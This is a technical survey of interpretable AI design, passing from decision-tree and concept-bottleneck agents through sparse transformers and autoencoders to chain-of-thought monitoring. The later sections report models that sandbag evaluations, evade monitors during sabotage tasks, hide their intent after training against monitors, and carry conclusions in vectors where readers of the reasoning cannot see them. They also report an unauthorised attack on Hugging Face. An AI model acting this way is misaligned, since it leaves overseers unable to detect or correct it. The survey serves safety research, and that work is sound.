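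The main benefit of the decision tree was that it could be verified. Bastani and colleagues used a simplified Pong in which one player keeps a ball in the air against a wall. They wrote the game and the tree as logical formulas and had a program search for any way to lose. The program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss, even though the tree had scored perfectly in 50 games. The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. The researchers added one node to the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected version never loses from the starting positions they covered.

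For Atari Pong, the researchers didn't have the exact rules of motion, so they could only check how far the inputs can change before the action changes. The check took under 3 seconds per situation for the decision tree. For a neural network, a leading tool took between 12 and 649 seconds each for four situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

A tree that a program can verify may still be too large for a person to understand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone can trace the rules behind any single action of a deep VIPER tree but couldn't work through the whole policy by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Trees also need meaningful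 inputs. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *ProtoX* that a tree that tests individual pixels would make little sense to people.

According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), researchers present concept bottlenecks as interpretable but rarely test this in studies with people.

### Programs and unfamiliar race tracks

A program can express rules for which a decision tree would need many tests, such as "steer in proportion to the distance from the centre of the road". In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) defined a small programming language and searched it for programs that imitate a trained network. One of their tasks was driving in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Restricting an agent to short programs can reduce its performance. Bastani and colleagues report that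 neural networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole.

In return, researchers hope that a simple program will work on tracks it has never seen. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later study of programs and trees for TORCS, tested this by training a tree on one track and running it on others. But programmed and neural drivers often differ in other ways. The programmed driver may use fewer sensors, and it may drive more slowly, which makes a crash on an unfamiliar bend less likely. A fair test would give the neural driver the same sensors and reward it for equal caution. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined TORCS and two other tasks and criticised the benchmarks. A program's success on a benchmark is weak evidence for the value of programs if the benchmark requires little that a network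 can't also express.

### What a list of present quantities forgets

The Doom agent's correct action depends on whether it already holds the green armour. A list of the objects in view doesn't include that fact, so a bottleneck limited to such a list would make the task impossible, except where the agent's position happened to reveal whether it had the armour. Neither a better detector nor a larger tree could fix this, because the needed concept is missing from the list.

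Most of the agents in this section use a few quantities from the recent past as their memory. SCoBots store each object's previous position, from which they can compute speed. VIPER's Pong tree receives the ball's velocity and the velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of its own paddle. The programs for TORCS can compare a sensor's latest reading with an earlier one. All of these memories are fully readable, but their designers had to choose the contents in advance.

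Even a small memory of this kind may affect performance. Delfosse and colleagues removed previous positions from the guided agent only in Boxing, where it scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the unguided agent. They also removed other concepts in that game, so restoring only the previous positions would show how much of the drop came from losing them.

For longer memories, a designer could add "holds the green armour" to the list and compute it by a fixed rule. This works if people know everything the agent will need to remember. The designer could instead make $g$ a recurrent network that learns to predict the concept from past images. A reader would then see the remembered fact but not how the hidden state stored it. The designer could also put the recurrent network after the bottleneck, where it would receive readable concepts but keep an opaque memory of them, much as the language model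 does in an agent that stores words.

### Leakage

A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't state, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because most bottlenecks pass on real numbers instead of a yes or no, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls soft encoding.

Suppose a Doom agent has a recurrent $g$ and a single concept, "red armour ahead". When the armour is ahead, $g$ outputs 0.9 if the agent holds the green armour and 0.8 if it doesn't. A reader would take both values as "yes", but $f$ can make the agent walk forward above 0.85 and turn away below it. The agent can then solve a task that it couldn't solve from the named concept alone. A reader who saw its good score might wrongly conclude that the concept was sufficient, because the memory of the green armour is hidden in the concept's exact value.

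The Pong shortcut is a different problem, because the opponent's vertical position was accurately named but the agent used it as a substitute for the ball's. SCoBots compute their concepts with fixed functions, so training can't make their values encode hidden information.

Koh and colleagues found a sign of leakage in an X-ray model trained jointly with little weight on the concepts. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its error rose slightly. If $f$ used the concepts as named, the true values should have lowered the error. But the error may also have risen because $f$ had only received predicted values and handled true ones badly.

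Several remedies exist, and some of them lower accuracy:

- Training $f$ on the true concepts keeps it from learning a hidden code. On the birds, this independent model made 24.0% errors, compared with 19.9% for the joint model, but it improved more when people corrected its concepts.
- Passing on probabilities instead of unlimited scores raised the joint model's error on birds from 19.9% to 22.4%. Corrections then worked better, because a person could set a concept directly to 0 or 1. With unlimited scores, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains, researchers have to pick a typical low or high value, usually the 5th or 95th percentile. Probabilities can still leak, as the Doom example shows.
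- Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would remove the code in that example. But a set of rounded concepts could still carry a code if $g$ deliberately got some of them wrong.
- A separate, unnamed path from the input to the decision gives the extra information somewhere else to go. The model is then only partly readable, and Koh and colleagues warn that the extra path may also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting a concept no longer has a clean effect.

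*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) tested an agent in small grid worlds with extra outputs that answer questions, such as which squares it can reach. The agent's choice of action doesn't have to pass through these outputs, so, as with a probe, the answers can be right without influencing its actions. Training for the answers as well as for control raised the overlap between predicted and truly reachable squares from 0.72 to 0.97 and lowered the agent's return from 0.89 to 0.82. There was no bottleneck to restrict the agent, and the loss probably arose because the two objectives competed for the same network. When the agent was trained only to answer questions, the overlap reached 0.99 and the return fell to 0.31.

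A model may predict concepts accurately without using the evidence that their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc methods to $g$ and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Such methods can mislead, but the bird data show how this could happen. All birds of a species have the same attributes in the training labels, so $g$ could identify a crow from its outline and then predict black wings without using the colour of the wings. The model would then decide the species before the bottleneck, in the part that nobody can read. Researchers could test this by recolouring the wings in a photograph and checking whether only the wing-colour concept changes.

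## Language models trained with sparse weights, and dictionaries fitted to ordinary ones

A concept bottleneck makes one layer readable but leaves the layers before it opaque. Other researchers have tried to simplify the whole network, mostly in language models, which predict the next piece of a text. This work is relevant because researchers have measured both approaches, building a model to be readable and inspecting it after training, on similar language models, and once on the same small model. However, these models are not agents, and what people read in them is not a memory of past observations.

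### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained language models in which most of these connections are missing. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

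The models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token of a text. Each position in this list is a residual channel. Two kinds of layer read from the channels and add to them. An MLP layer processes each token separately, while an attention layer moves information between tokens by averaging the values of the tokens so far. As in the Atari agent with attention, a query sets the weights in this average, and tokens whose keys match the current token's query get more weight.

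Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To find the part of a model that performs a task, they pruned the model by giving each node a learned switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value. They trained the switches to keep both the number of nodes left on and the task loss low. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, averaged over examples. Their usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

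### A circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for choosing the right one has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. It works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening quote. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
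2. In a later attention layer, the first neuron provides the key and the second provides the value. The query at the last token is always positive, so most of the attention goes to the opening quote.
3. The layer copies the value to the last token. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

In an invented example, the product of query and key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then receives an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 0.94. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the layer outputs about 0.94 when the opening quote is double and −0.94 when it is single.

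This circuit performs the task almost perfectly without the rest of the model. In general, removing a task's circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely impaired performance on that task. But the two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 connections may do something else in other kinds of code. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data and others did not.

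The researchers used another circuit to predict mistakes. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and closes two brackets instead of one if the average exceeds a threshold. In a simplified example, one bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates a flat list from a nested one. But two brackets in 40 tokens also average 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake.

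These predictions are strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits this closely. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes by pruning a sparse model and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. However, the comparison doesn't account for compute, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If compute were matched, as the definition of performance cost requires, the dense model would perform far better.

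Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training could choose from more possible connections and each neuron had fewer nonzero ones. Larger models therefore reduce the trade-off between capability and interpretability but don't remove it. More training data usually improved the predictions but made the circuits larger.

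Sparse models need more compute partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The researchers put an H100 chip's speed at about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units. They expect better software to recover some of the loss but don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge in 2026. Large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the existing small models, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

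### Whether a pruned circuit belongs to the model

Pruning can find a circuit that performs a task differently from the full model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

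Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", required about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", which should continue with "him". Matching the first name's gender gives the right pronoun, and so does choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences. Drori pruned it 100 times, using only sentences with one male and one female name, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when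 both names had the same gender. Someone who read one of these circuits would conclude that the model used the second rule.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not sparse training itself. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on a similar pruning method, so it might change under a stricter one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. This demanding test takes values that the explanation treats as equivalent or irrelevant, replaces them with values from other inputs, and checks that performance stays the same.

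*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of task circuits. It reports that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. This supports sparse training more directly than small circuits do.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are simple, mostly linear maps that translate one model's activations into the other's before every layer. They also ran hybrids that used one model's early layers and the other's later layers, and trained the sparse model and bridges to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

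The researchers then selected a channel in the sparse model that represented the quote type. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the sparse channel would change if the quote were single, and used a bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they edited a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

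These interventions show that the translated directions influence the dense model's output, but the dense model may compute the quote type with a different circuit, much as a finite-state copy of an agent can match its score without working the same way. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder analyses a trained model without changing it. Researchers record the activations $x$ at one point in the model and train a separate network to describe them with a small number of features:

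$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b.$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ computes a strength for each feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{dec}$ contains a direction for each feature, and these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing, even if single neurons represent several.

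The language model loses no performance, but the explanation leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses, and even a small error can matter. Suppose the activation is (3.7, 3.4) and the autoencoder, with $b = 0$, reconstructs it as (4, 3), using one feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and strength 5. The squared error is 0.25, about 1% of the activation's squared length. If the next layer multiplies the first number by −3 and the second by 4 and adds the results, it gets 2.5 from the real activation and 0 from the reconstruction, so its output depends entirely on the part the reconstruction missed.

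Researchers therefore substitute the reconstruction for the real activation, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common way to report the result:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{recon}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}},$$

where $L_{clean}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{recon}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{zero}$ the loss when the activation is all zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

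This measure can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because a model with its activations set to zero performs extremely badly. With hypothetical losses of 2.00 for the unmodified model, 2.18 with the reconstruction and 12.00 with zeros, the score is 98.2%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported a score of 98.2% for an autoencoder with 16 million features fitted to GPT-4. They preferred a different comparison, in which GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By that measure, the features miss a good deal of what makes GPT-4 better than smaller models.

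In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained the autoencoder for a short final period to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This reduced the increase in loss by 20 to 50%. On other tests of the features, some scores rose and others fell.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features are real. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, autoencoders fitted to language models with random weights had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores to those fitted to trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders whose random dictionary directions had changed only slightly in training preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones.

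### Both routes on one small model

Researchers usually can't check whether an autoencoder has found the correct features, because nobody knows what they are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model whose correct features they knew. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and constrained its activations instead of its weights. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute for each token.

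To measure how interpretable a neuron was, they had another language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new texts. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense model of the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

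The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model to predict text equally well. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights, but the constraint is also weaker, because each neuron can still connect to all the residual channels. The confidence intervals for the sparse and dense models don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of 100 neurons, because the researchers trained each model once.

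Korznikov and colleagues then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the output of one MLP layer. That output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, so it has exactly the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. They also gave the autoencoder the right number of features and the right limit on how many could be active. It reconstructed the output with a normalised error of only 0.038, but the average similarity between a neuron's true vector and the closest feature was 0.465, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

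A transcoder, which also uses few active features but predicts the layer's output from its input instead of from the output itself, did better. Its error was 0.010, and its average similarity to the true vectors was 0.709. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that training a model to imitate a computation identifies features more reliably than training it to reconstruct the result. The experiment also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong.

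### Whether the features are useful

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether autoencoder features, even if they don't match the model's own, help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The tests included requests unlike those in training. The features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

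*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found that classifiers based on autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The features also looked promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that some future kind of autoencoder might be more useful.

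These comparisons favour probes because the researchers already knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may be more useful for discovering things nobody has thought to label. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses one to find specific kinds of text on which language models perform differently.

In earlier work on changing a model's behaviour, Google DeepMind researchers found that a single autoencoder feature for anger worked better in the language model GPT-2 XL than an existing steering vector, which is a direction added to the activations to change the output. For weddings, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the steering vector worked slightly worse than the original.

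A dictionary may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that an ordinary language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. They traced circuits directly through these neurons, which avoids a dictionary's reconstruction error.

### A larger model built around concepts

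Guide Labs has built a larger language model, Steerling-8B, to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output layer. To train it, the company developed a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. As in RETAIN, this sum covers only the last stage of the computation, and an ordinary transformer computes the concepts.

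The developers claim that the bottleneck reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. They base this on matched models trained with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute. They also report that the larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. They used the smaller models' results to predict Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11, but that error is too large to confirm that the reduction in the full model's performance is small.

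They report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, but those models had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The shortfall could come from the concept layer, the smaller amount of compute, or differences in the training data. Training a copy of Steerling-8B without the concept layer on the same 1.35 trillion tokens would show how much of the shortfall the layer causes.

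## Language-model agents: memory in text and memory in vectors

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to its input. Much of the agent's memory is text that anyone can read. Developers adopted text memory because it made models more capable, and its readability was a side effect. Several newer designs move part of the memory into vectors.

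### Where the agent keeps its memory

The model's input, or context, contains its instructions, the results of earlier commands and what the model has written. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they act or answer. For each token in the context, every layer computes vectors that the model can retrieve when it processes later tokens. Programs cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them.

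Some agents also save notes or summaries in files and load them in a later session. The cached vectors are usually gone by then, so information from the earlier session can reach the new one only through the notes and any changes the agent made to its environment. This makes the notes a bottleneck, like the stored words in Semantic HELM.

Within a session, an agent can carry information forward in its vectors without writing it down. Suppose it reads a log, its vectors come to represent that the task is a test, and it writes just "read the log". Attention can later retrieve those vectors, so the conclusion can affect what the agent does without being visible to someone who reads only the chain of thought.

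*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a different limit on the vectors. A layer can retrieve only what earlier layers computed, so information moves through the layers in one direction. If a model has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes ten, it can complete six steps that depend on one another, and looking back at earlier tokens doesn't raise that number. To do a seventh step, it has to write an intermediate result as a token, which then enters at the first layer.

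Long calculations must therefore leave some trace in the text, but short ones need not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes cases where a model must write out its reasoning from cases where it only tends to. The tendency is less reliable, because a change in training could remove it without making the model worse at the task.

### The capacity of a token and of a vector

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, which is the most that about 3,900 tokens could carry. Ordinary text carries far less per token, because many tokens are predictable from the ones before.

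But the figure for the vector is its storage capacity, and the network may use only a small part of it. Many slightly different vectors have the same effect on the next layer, and features that share dimensions interfere with one another. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model gains from passing on vectors instead of words.

### Reasoning without words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut. Normally a model converts its final vector $h_t$ into a token $w_t$, and the next input is that token's embedding $E(w_t)$. During its reasoning, a Coconut model skips the token:

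$$x_{t+1} = E(w_t) \quad \text{(text)}, \qquad x_{t+1} = h_t \quad \text{(Coconut)}.$$

Hao and colleagues found that such a vector can represent several possible next steps. In a search for a route from A to F, where A leads to B and C, a model might write down B and have to backtrack if B is a dead end. A vector could keep both options. The model could also write "B or C", but such lists grow quickly, since three choices at each of four steps make 81 routes. A vector of fixed length also can't distinguish an unlimited number of routes.

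Coconut outperformed written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search, and Hao and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. This is evidence that words can be an inefficient format for search. It doesn't show that vectors are better for tasks with one obvious sequence of steps, where there are no alternatives to consider.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a later method, CODI, which trains a model to give the right answer while matching its internal vectors, at certain steps, to those of a teacher that reasons in text. The study used both kinds of model, built on GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The largest of these has about 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies use as agents.

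A fair comparison between text and vectors would use the same base model and training problems, and report accuracy together with the number of passes through the network. Each vector step takes about as much computation as a token, so a model that replaces 40 tokens with six vectors saves 34 passes. Even this comparison would favour written reasoning, because the base model would have learned from enormous amounts of text and never have received its own vectors as input. CODI's training gives vectors an advantage, because its teacher model has already written out useful steps.

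Another design, called a "looped transformer" or "recurrent depth", repeats part of the network before it produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that in studies such models have matched ordinary transformers with 50 to 90% less computing power. In the example with 60 layers, three extra passes through a block of 20 layers would allow 12 dependent steps between tokens instead of six, so the model would need to write down less of its reasoning.

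| Design | What the next step receives | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A token, plus cached vectors from earlier tokens | Every token |
| Coconut and CODI | A vector in place of a token | The final answer and any steps left in words |
| Looped transformer | A block's output, returned to the same block | Tokens written after the loops |
| Prefix Sliding | The first instructions and the last several thousand reasoning tokens | Every token, if the developer saves a copy |

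Prefix Sliding, which Kahn also describes, saves computation by discarding many of the tokens from the middle of the agent's reasoning. A complete log would then contain text the agent can no longer use, so someone who read a warning in the middle of the log couldn't assume that the agent remembered it.

Companies may also prefer hidden reasoning for commercial reasons. Kahn points out that hiding the reasoning makes it harder for rivals to distil a model, or train their own model on its outputs.

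### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The monitor is typically another language model that reads the agent's reasoning, actions or both. OpenAI used 13 evaluations with 24 environments, of three kinds:

- The researchers change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect why the behaviour changed.
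- A problem has a few valid solutions that experts have listed, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- The researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether code exploits a flaw in its test, and the monitor has to predict it.

One of OpenAI's charts uses a summary score called G-mean², which is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of runs with cheating and clears 90% of runs without cheating scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none of the runs without cheating.

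In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible.

OpenAI then trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. It measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces, which cover science, mathematics and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. A plausible reason is that a large model can do more computation in its vectors for each token it writes.

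OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two measures of what a developer gives up to make a model easier to monitor. Suppose a large model solves 70% of problems with one unit of computing power and 73% with three, while a small model needs three units to solve 70%. Choosing the small model then means either using two extra units for equal performance or losing three percentage points of performance at equal computing power.

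These figures are invented. OpenAI marks the real differences with arrows on a chart and describes the loss of capability as small, without giving a number. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the loss might be larger on unfamiliar work. However, a small model is cheaper to train, and the comparison at equal running cost leaves out that saving, which would offset some of the loss.

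This tax comes from relying more on written reasoning, not from using text instead of vectors, because both models in the comparison write their reasoning.

Another OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, uses "monitorability tax" for the improvement in agents that developers forgo when they don't train strongly against a monitor of the chain of thought. In the paper's experiments, agents lost reward when the monitor found cheating. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they still cheated at a significant rate and their reasoning hid their intent.

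To get more information with less computation, OpenAI also tested asking the agent a question after it had finished, such as whether it had used a hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the agent's original reasoning had been short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the agent's reply and not the new chain of thought. Developers can limit the questions to suspicious cases, so the method doesn't require extra computation on every task.

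None of these scores directly measures faithfulness. Written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer, and a monitor may still guess correctly from what remains. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the reasoning's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of the time scored high. However, the written reasoning could be clear and complete even if the model had reached its answer another way. Emmons and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade monitoring.

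### Monitorability in 2026

In the 2025 study, two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs hardly changed monitorability, apart from an increase early in training. OpenAI warned that larger runs might reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

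When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be possible mostly on tasks that require little reasoning. This fits the limit that the number of layers sets on how much a model can calculate without written steps, since a short calculation can stay within that limit.

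The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, the technical report on the model, as finding that monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations, which don't include such instructions. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the card reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter output can't be the whole explanation.

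Kahn reports that Astra also uses recurrent depth in part of its network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture. He and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited this looping to keep the reasoning legible. Larger models, more reinforcement learning and looping could each contribute to the decline. Comparing two versions of Astra trained alike, one with loops and one without, would show how much of the decline is due to looping.

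Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said investigators could lose the ability to read a model's chain of thought. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

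OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its chain of thought. One option is to read the vectors directly.

### Reading the words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, looked inside trained Claude models for representations that the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to a vector at one layer would affect the model's present and later output. For layer $\ell$, they compute

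$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later token $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects what a vector generally disposes the model to say rather than its effect in one sentence. To read a vector, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual conversion from vectors to token scores:

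$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. To build the lens, the researchers compute one matrix per layer, which they can then use on any text. They don't have to train a second network, as they would for a sparse autoencoder.

The lists included intermediate results that the model never wrote. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. The calculation is short enough to fit within the layers, so it needs no written reasoning.

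Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these representations by swapping one for another. Each token has a direction in the vector space. If a vector has a coordinate of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the edit changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" in this way changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6.

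On 50 questions of this type, with an unstated intermediate fact, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out how many legs it has. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

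The researchers also checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the vector. They built representations of concepts by another method and split each into a small part made of J-lens directions (the J-space component) and a remainder. The last column shows what happened when they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

| Task and measure of success | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
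|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen: new item among the top five outputs | 59% | 5% | 0% |
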